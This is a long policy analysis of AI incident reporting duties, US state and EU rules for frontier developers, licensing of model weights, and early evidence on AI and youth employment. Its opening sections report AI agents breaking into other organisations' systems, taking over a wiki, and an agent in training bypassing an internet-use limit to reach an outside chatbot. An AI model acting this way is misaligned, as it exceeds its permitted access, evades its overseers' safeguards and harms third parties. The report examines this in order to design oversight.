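OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face would have been on time under any of the four rules. It came one day after staff made the connection, when Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in publicly. In the Medicare case, the victim didn't know about the break-in, and OpenAI took 29 days. Reporting duties are therefore most useful where the company holds all the evidence.

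A simpler trigger for reporting would be any unauthorised access by a developer's model to somebody else's system, whatever the damage. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about such incidents, and it was still searching about 50 petabytes of records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the search goes back to November 2025. The number of reports would probably be manageable, since an office with a few specialists could read a hundred short reports from one company in a year.

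All four reporting deadlines start running only when somebody knows or believes that an incident has occurred, so none would have covered the 54 days before OpenAI's record. A company that never searches its logs would find nothing to report. Legislators could start the deadline when a company should have known of an incident, but courts might take years to decide what it should have noticed. A duty to keep the logs of agents with internet access and search them every week would be easier to enforce. The search that found the Medicare break-in costs OpenAI more than $500,000 a day, partly because it has to cover many months at once.

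### OpenAI's own deadlines and the Australian review

The public can learn something about a model even from incidents that damage nobody's security. In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and filled it with posts. OpenAI knew but kept quiet because it didn't consider this a security incident, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, and Reuters broke the story in September. Fortune (2026) reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose it. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but did not say when it arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* observes that the case doesn't fit cleanly into any of the EU code's categories.

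OpenAI then set itself deadlines in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those where it may have to notify outsiders, have no fixed limit, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI could therefore take as long as it likes to make a case like Medicare public. The company now promises to tell the victims at once, and it told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

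Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review on 10 November. The recommendation on reporting is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). This is weaker than the mandate announced in the headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation sets neither a deadline nor a start date. Albanese said national standards due by the end of the year would require companies to notify the government. Legislation is planned for 2027, and a new regulator would be able to impose penalties and test models.

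### Pauses, the FTC and the channel to Beijing

The companies acted fastest. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack on 25 July. In August it paused the part of training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, and on 28 August it restarted its largest planned training run, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted hacking tests by outside firms and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

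OpenAI soon paused work again. On 20 September an agent in training bypassed a limit on internet use and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. It said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. No government ordered any of these pauses, so each company could decide when its safeguards were good enough to restart.

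An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC can demand documents and sue over unfair or deceptive practices, though such cases usually take years. These powers are better suited to a company that lied to customers about its security than to one whose agent broke into a third party's website.

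On 25 September the United States announced regular talks with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing could easily mistake the break-in for an attack by US intelligence, and a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But US officials can explain only what they know. If the company took 29 days to tell them, as OpenAI did with Australia, China might retaliate long before anyone used the channel.

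### Objections to early reporting

Early reports often contain mistakes. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts how both companies corrected their first accounts of the July attack. But Hugging Face's first announcement was still useful, because the company advised users to replace their access tokens even though it could not name the attacker. Similarly, Services Australia didn't need to know why the agent had broken in before taking a website offline.

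Waiting for certainty before reporting also carries risks. Suppose 100 organisations each have an open flaw, and a criminal has a 2% chance per week of finding each one. If the company that knows about the flaws waits 29 days before telling anyone, criminals will find about eight in that time. A short first report followed by a fuller one avoids most of this risk. METR proposes a similar two-stage approach for investigations, with the basic facts first and a full inquiry over weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

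Reports can also expose weaknesses to attackers. This is a good reason to delay publishing them, but not to delay telling the victim. The Australian public heard about the Medicare flaw only after the website had been offline for more than a week. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. A government office that collects such reports still becomes a target for spies, so the first report should leave out technical details that only the victim needs.

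Fear of liability is harder to address, because companies rarely admit to it. Kwon gave other reasons for the delay, and OpenAI says it would welcome mandatory reporting. It had little reason to fear liability after its experience in Australia, where police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A company facing a large damages claim might be less candid. The American infrastructure statute addresses this fear by keeping the report out of court, but the victim can still sue over the attack and prove it with other evidence. Australia is expected to give some protection from penalties to companies that report on time.

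### What aviation does differently

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

The US aviation regulator set up a reporting programme the next year, but many pilots did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it handed the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots and removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days generally escapes a fine or suspension. The ten days start when the pilot knew or should have known of the violation, and the AI rules could use the same starting point. Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations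 are not protected. Denmark gave air traffic controllers similar protection in 2001, and their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900.

The Danish figures are good evidence that fear of punishment discourages reporting, but weaker evidence that protecting AI companies from punishment would be enough to make them candid. Pilots risk their own lives if a hazard goes unreported, and other people can usually see a crash. OpenAI's staff were in no danger from the flaw in the Medicare website, and the company held almost all the evidence. Voluntary reporting suits near misses inside a company, such as the alert of 27 June, but companies should be required to report break-ins at other organisations and penalised if they don't.

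Airlines, too, must report accidents immediately to the National Transportation Safety Board, which usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month and its conclusions a year or two later. Lawyers can't use its findings on the cause in a suit for damages, which makes it easier for airlines and manufacturers to cooperate. The board decides what to examine and what to publish. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI chose the period under study and could black out parts of the result, so an equivalent board for AI would need a legal right to the logs.

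## State laws, EU powers and a voluntary accord: the duties of AI developers

Three American states, the European Union and the White House have each asked the largest AI developers to do more than report incidents. Illinois will require them to hire outside auditors. The European Commission can demand their documents and test their models. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The three approaches include some of the same duties but differ in who may inspect a company and who can force it to change.

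### Three states and one template

Illinois is the third state, after California and New York, to adopt a comprehensive law on frontier AI, and all three laws follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

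Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the developer writes most of the rules itself. It must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, and how it uses third parties to assess the risks. The law sets no minimum, so a company that promised only RAND's SL2 and kept its promise would comply.

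The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also called SB 315, repeats the clause on weights almost word for word. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't have to publish a framework or be audited until 1 January 2028. The other duties apply from 2027. Large developers must file a yearly statement with the state's emergency management agency, mostly giving names, addresses, owners and contacts, publish a transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and send the agency summaries of their internal risk assessments. The later date for frameworks makes little practical difference to the security of weights, because the same companies have had to publish frameworks under California's law since January 2026.

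Illinois's law is the first in America to require an annual audit of AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law firm Akerman notes that California and New York have no clear mechanism yet for checking whether a developer follows its own framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from disclosure to verification.

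From 2028, the audit will work like this:

1. The developer hires an auditor with experience of AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid notes.
3. The auditor reports any material departure from the law's requirements, including the developer's own framework, and assesses its internal controls.
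4. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general.

An auditor can therefore catch a company that breaks its promises, but has no duty to judge whether the promises were good enough. Akerman compares this to securities law, which makes companies disclose facts and leaves investors to judge them. This approach is weaker for AI because an investor who dislikes what a company discloses can refuse to buy its shares, whereas a hospital attacked with a stolen model may never have dealt with the developer.

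The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who will usually want to be hired again next year. California has tried to address this problem with laws enacted in October that set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

The penalties are small for companies of this size. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes, so an embarrassing audit report may worry it more than the fine. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and private citizens can't sue under the Act. The penalty clause provides for fines but not for orders to improve security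 or withdraw a model.

Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains that California's attorney general also enforces that state's law. He is the only one of the three who could have brought a case during 2026, because the other two laws take effect in January 2027.

The Illinois law does cover models that the public cannot use. Every three months, a large developer has to send the emergency agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards have to cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. The Hugging Face attack supports this argument, because the agents responsible were still being tested.

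### What the European Commission can demand

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the buildings and machines that hold it.

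The voluntary code of practice defines adequate protection. Developers that sign it set a security goal that covers at least non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers they should expect, which is close to RAND's SL3. Anthropic, which signed the code, admitted in August that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders, so the Commission has an obvious reason to ask whether it meets that goal. Under the code, outside evaluators should also test the riskiest models, with some exceptions. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

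The Commission's AI Office can first demand documents. If these are insufficient, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for technical access, including to source code. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a dangerous model. The Commission can then require the developer to fix the problem, or to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU.

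A developer that breaks the AI Act, ignores such a request or supplies false information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, or about 11 days' turnover. Developers can challenge fines in the EU's courts.

These powers are much stronger than those of the three states, but by early December 2026 the Commission had held them for only four months. Its cases against large technology companies have often taken years. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply with the rules.

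### A one-page promise at the White House

The accord's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign it.

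Each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and so will an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), adds that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

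Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't set up a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a common testing method. Two companies could therefore hire auditors who test different things, and both could claim to have kept the promise. The four layers also don't include showing the auditor's report to the public or a government.

The accord sets no penalty for companies that break it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it morally binding. Other laws could still give it some force. The FTC could sue a company that advertised audits that never took place. California already forbids developers to make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois will do so from January. A company that signed the accord and then did nothing might still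 avoid being sued if it made no public claims about its controls.

| | Illinois law | EU AI Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | An auditor whom the developer hires | The Commission's AI Office or experts it appoints | An internal team and an outside auditor whom the company chooses |
| What they may see | Everything reasonably necessary | Documents, the model and source code | Whatever the company agrees to show |
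| Who receives the result | The state and the public, with redactions | The Commission | A committee of the company's board |
| Who can compel a change | Nobody directly; the attorney general can seek fines | The Commission | Nobody outside the company |
| Largest penalty for a company with revenue of 20 billion | $3 million per violation | €600 million | None |

Suppose a developer promises that two employees must approve every copy of its model's weights, then drops the second approval to save time. An auditor in Illinois should find this, though perhaps not for a year, and the public would learn of it unless the developer redacted that finding. The Commission could order the company to restore the approval, but only if it knew to ask about it. Under the accord, the board's committee might hear of the change first and act the same week, or it might decide that faster research was worth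 the risk.

### Attempts to override the states

The companies would prefer a single set of national rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, says that conflicting state laws especially burden small businesses. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

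The argument about conflict is weaker for the three laws on frontier AI, because they share a template and apply only to a few rich companies. SB 315 lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has recognised as equivalent. The federal document would have to require independent audits, so the voluntary accord would not qualify. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have accepted developers that agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements.

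Congress has not overridden the states so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents as protection from inconsistent and costly state laws. A president can't repeal a state's law, so the order set up a group of federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose AI laws were "onerous".

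In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists three main attempts to override state AI laws over the past year, none of them a statute: the order, a White House framework and this proposed statement.

Even without a statute, though, pressure can lead a state to weaken its AI law. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. Other groups had also wanted changes, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

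The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. That could have blocked the part of the Illinois law that goes beyond California's.

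The elections of November 2026 made that less likely by giving Democrats majorities in both houses from January. On 19 November Trahan proposed a federal minimum instead, which would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Three days after Trahan's proposal, the nation's governors asked Congress to handle national and international risks and leave states room to govern how people use AI (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Trump could still veto a bill. Somebody would also have to decide whether a state law is stronger than the federal one, which is hard if the state law has tougher audits but slower reporting.

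### Licences for weights

Under licensing, the government must give permission before a company acts, rather than checking the company afterwards. A licence could cover training a model or publishing its weights, as well as exports.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, unless anyone could already download them. Companies from the United States and close allies could move weights to many places without applying. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it, arguing that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the countries it treated less favourably.

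The rule would have done little against theft, because spies would have ignored the licence requirement. It mainly affected where companies could lawfully store their own models. Oddly, its exemption for published weights meant that a developer needed permission to send a file to one customer in Brazil but could publish the same file worldwide without permission.

The department used export control differently on 12 June 2026. It told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic had launched both models only three days earlier. It couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched them off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

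None of the three approaches above could have stopped a model this quickly. But the directive also cut off American customers, including defenders who were using the models to find flaws in their own software. It relied on an unusual reading of "export", because customers of a hosted model receive its answers but not its weights. A court might reject that reading, and a department that can impose an order by letter can also withdraw it in private negotiations.

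### Once the weights are public

A licence can't undo the release of a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Khawam accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. For example, large models need many expensive chips, so a government can restrict the hardware or the companies that rent it out. These restrictions are less effective against smaller models, which run on a few ordinary machines.

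The government could also act before publication, when only one company holds the model's weights. This would work for American developers but not for Moonshot or Alibaba, which don't need Washington's permission to publish. A strict American licence could even leave users with no open-weight models except Chinese ones. It might still allow time for repairs if the American model was several months ahead. The case for a licence therefore depends on how far the model is ahead of those already available. For a similar reason, the EU's code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download.

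Another objection is based on the US First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A federal appeal court held in 1999 that his code was speech and that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained it. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the decision never became a binding precedent. Another appeal court agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

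The comparison between source code and weights is imperfect. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, while a training program produces billions of weights that nobody can read as an argument. A government could also say that it is restricting what the file can do, regardless of the ideas it expresses, and courts generally allow such restrictions more readily. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and criticise a model, and a government with the power to license weights might favour models whose answers it likes.

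Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing system should include the protections that speech requires. American courts set out these protections in film censorship cases. The censor must decide within a short fixed time and, if it refuses permission, go to court quickly and prove its case there. For weights, this could let a developer publish unless the government obtained a court order within, say, 30 days. The deadline would also protect developers from officials who never answer.

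### The call to slow down together

Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate how fast it develops models, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Employees of AI companies also called for a coordinated slowdown.

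They stressed coordination because a company that slows down alone mostly helps its competitors, whereas none would fall behind the others if all of them paused. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If one company paused for three months while its rivals' models kept improving at that rate, those models would complete tasks about 1.6 times as long as before.

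But companies that agree to slow AI development may be breaking antitrust law. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" development, and the accord's regular meetings on standards could raise similar concerns. Customers have a fair complaint if the leading companies agree to delay better models while charging the same prices. A law that set the pace would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would no longer be setting it by agreement among themselves.

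Trump refused, saying on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, Associated Press reported. At the signing of the accord, his vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

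A serious argument for Trump's position is that China might not slow down. A joint pause in America would also shorten defenders' head start. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones on hacking tasks, so a three-month pause could shrink that gap to between one and four months if open-weight developers kept working. The pause would still help if it gave companies time to contain their own agents, because developers of weaker models couldn't yet cause the same incidents. Its value depends mostly on what the companies do during those months, which evaluators inside the companies could at least report on.

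In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

### Rules that can change

Legislators can write a lasting general duty and leave the technical details to a standard that others revise. The Illinois law does this by making developers explain how they follow national and international standards and review their frameworks every year. From 2029, the emergency agency must also propose updates to the law each January. This approach works only if the standards are good and companies have to follow them. A developer in Illinois could weaken its own security promise and still comply, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A better clause would let an agency set a minimum, such as full SL3, and raise it after consultation.

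A threshold lets stricter duties apply to new models without another vote. The threshold of 10^26 calculations comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Only a handful of models exceed it today, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Many of the models above the threshold may be ordinary products by 2030.

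The threshold will also miss capable models. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a model trained at the start of 2028 could match one from October 2023 with about a seventy-sixth of the calculations. Distillation lets more capable models fall below the threshold, because the Illinois definition counts the computing used to train and adjust the student model but doesn't mention the teacher's. The California Legislature expected part of this problem, and wrote in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies might one day need further legislation.

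The EU can adjust more easily, because the Commission can change the Act's threshold without a new statute and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. A threshold based on what a model can do, such as completing a simulated attack on a company network, would match the danger more closely, but it would need a test that developers cannot rig and an independent tester. The number of calculations used to train a model is easier to check, so it makes sense to use that number to decide which models to test, and to base the stricter duties on the test results.

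An expiry date forces legislators to look at a rule again, but it matters which rule expires. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year override of state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". AISI's two estimates of how fast hacking skills improve give some idea of what he means. Over three years, the length of task that a model can complete would grow about 23-fold if it doubled every eight months, and about 200-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months.

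Expiry dates are riskier for protections, because a divided legislature may fail to renew a rule that most of its members support. The 2015 law that lets American companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law lapsed on 30 September 2025 for this reason, and Congress revived it only in November. A safer arrangement makes the duty to protect model weights permanent and puts the expiry date on the technical details, but keeps the old details in force until new ones replace them.

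## Sudden job losses: what unemployment insurance in 2020 shows

Rules for AI developers don't help a worker whose employer replaces her with software. As of early December 2026, nobody had shown that AI had caused mass job losses. Several studies found fewer young people working in the jobs most exposed to AI, but economists disagreed about why. A government can still ask how its benefit offices would cope with mass job losses. US offices faced them in spring 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy and tens of millions of people applied for unemployment benefits.

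### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how far a language model could take over their tasks.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of 22 to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is now 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%.

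The gap exists because employers hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI as an aid.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Their sample leans towards large firms, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Employment in exposed and less exposed jobs had also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT. The most important caveat is workers' education. In a sample going back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves that fall to 9 points. This could mean that something other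 than AI is hurting graduates, or that AI is hurting them because it does the kind of work they do.

Results from other records are mixed. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that early-career employment fell 12% in the most exposed industries and states over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. In Germany, full-time employment of 20 to 24-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell from about 279,000 to 239,000 between 2022 and 2026, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *Ifo*, although total employment in those occupations grew slightly. In Canada, by contrast, the monthly hiring rate for young people fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI (from 4% to 3.3%) than in jobs AI could replace (from 3.2% to 3%), according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

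### Remote work and graduate unemployment

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) think many studies have blamed AI for an effect of working from home. A new employee learns more slowly when she rarely sees her colleagues, and supervising her takes more of their time. The jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with, so the effect of remote work may look like an effect of AI in a study that measures only exposure to AI.

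The study examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from four English-speaking countries between 2017 and 2025. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When the two were analyzed together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

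When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested their result against Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, the 18-point gap shrank only to 15 points. Both results could be right, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure the number of young workers, while Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of new hires. Lambert and Schindler, whose data end in 2025, do not rule out large effects of AI on the labour market.

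Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in unemployment in the summer of 2026, when a new class of graduates entered the job market and more employers were using AI. Using the government's monthly household survey, they compared graduates aged 22 to 25 with older graduates and with young people without degrees. They found no significant rise relative to either group, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

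The rate for June to August was 7.3% (Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων*). It had been between 6.3% and 7.8% in the summers since 2022 (TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*). But surveys can miss moderate changes in a small group. In a simple random sample of 1,000 graduates, a measured rate of 7.3% would be compatible with a true rate from about 5.7% to 8.9%.

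Employment in exposed jobs also falls without raising unemployment when a graduate who wanted to be a programmer works in a café instead. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York figure that 42% of recent graduates were underemployed in the second quarter of 2026, meaning they had jobs that don't usually need a degree. The share was already around 40% before ChatGPT, so most of this underemployment has causes other than AI.

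In the two years after adopting AI, the American companies that invested most in it increased their entry-level staff by 12%, according to a study reported in NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). This seems to contradict the idea that AI replaces beginners, but it doesn't show that AI created the jobs, because a growing company can afford both more software and more staff.

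The wider labour market gave little sign of mass layoffs. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reports that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but unemployment dipped to 4%, partly because 178,000 people left the workforce. Weekly new claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026).

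Low claims are good evidence against a wave of layoffs but weak evidence about hiring. American unemployment insurance generally requires a record of recent work, so a graduate who has never been hired usually can't claim it.

### How quickly the money came in 2020

In early March 2020 Americans filed about 210,000 new unemployment claims a week. They filed about 3 million in the week ending 21 March and about 6 million the week after, nearly 30 times the usual number. The previous weekly record, set in 1982, was 695,000.

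The government knew about the job losses almost immediately, because the Labor Department publishes each week's claims the following Thursday. Congress also acted quickly, and President Trump signed the CARES Act on 27 March, the day after the first record figure came out. The Act added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit until the end of July, paid for 13 extra weeks of benefits, and created a temporary programme for the self-employed and others whom the ordinary system didn't cover.

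States took longer to deliver the money than it had taken to pass the law. The Labor Department's inspector general found that states took an average of 25 days to start paying the $600, 38 days to start the programme for the self-employed and 50 days to start the extra weeks. The federal standard is that a state should make at least 87% of first payments within two or three weeks, depending on its rules. About nine in ten payments met that deadline before the pandemic, but only between a half and two-thirds did for much of mid-2020. In September a review in California found that nearly 600,000 people had waited more than three weeks, and the state stopped accepting new claims for two weeks to catch up.

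Federal money for running state unemployment offices depends largely on their workload. Unemployment was very low in 2019, so the offices had few staff when claims surged in 2020. California hired thousands more, but experienced clerks had to stop processing claims to train them.

Many states also paid benefits using programs written decades earlier in COBOL, a 1959 programming language, and New Jersey's governor asked for volunteers who knew it. Changing a benefit rule meant finding every part of the program that used that rule, and few of the people who had written the programs still worked for the states. Ordinary government offices seldom offer enough pay or status to attract good programmers.

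Florida and Michigan both had serious problems with newer software. Florida had replaced its system in 2013, yet the website failed under the load and the state had to hand out paper forms. Michigan had earlier used its new system to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud without a person checking the accusations. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of them and found that 93% were wrong. Florida needed to test its system with far more users than it expected, and Michigan needed a clerk to look at each accusation before the state demanded money back.

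### Why everyone got the same $600

Many members of Congress wanted benefits that replaced each person's lost wages in full. The states' computers could not calculate this quickly, because they would have had to look up each person's earnings and apply a new formula. Adding a fixed amount to every payment was much easier. The average worker earned a little under $1,000 a week and the average benefit was a little under $400, so an extra $600 roughly filled the gap.

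It did so only on average. Suppose a state pays half of previous wages, up to $450 a week.

| Previous weekly wage | State benefit | With $600 added | Share of wage replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $250 | $850 | 170% |
| $900 | $450 | $1,050 | 117% |
| $1,500 | $450 | $1,050 | 70% |

Economists at the University of Chicago calculated that 76% of eligible workers could receive more in unemployment benefits than they had earned at work. This was unfair to people who kept working in low-paid jobs, and critics expected it to discourage the unemployed from looking for work. Later studies found that the benefits had only a small effect on job-finding in 2020, but jobs were scarce and many people feared infection, so the effect could be larger in normal times.

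The $600 payments also attracted criminals, particularly to the programme for the self-employed, which at first let people state their earnings without proof. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, estimated from samples of claims in 2023 that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic.

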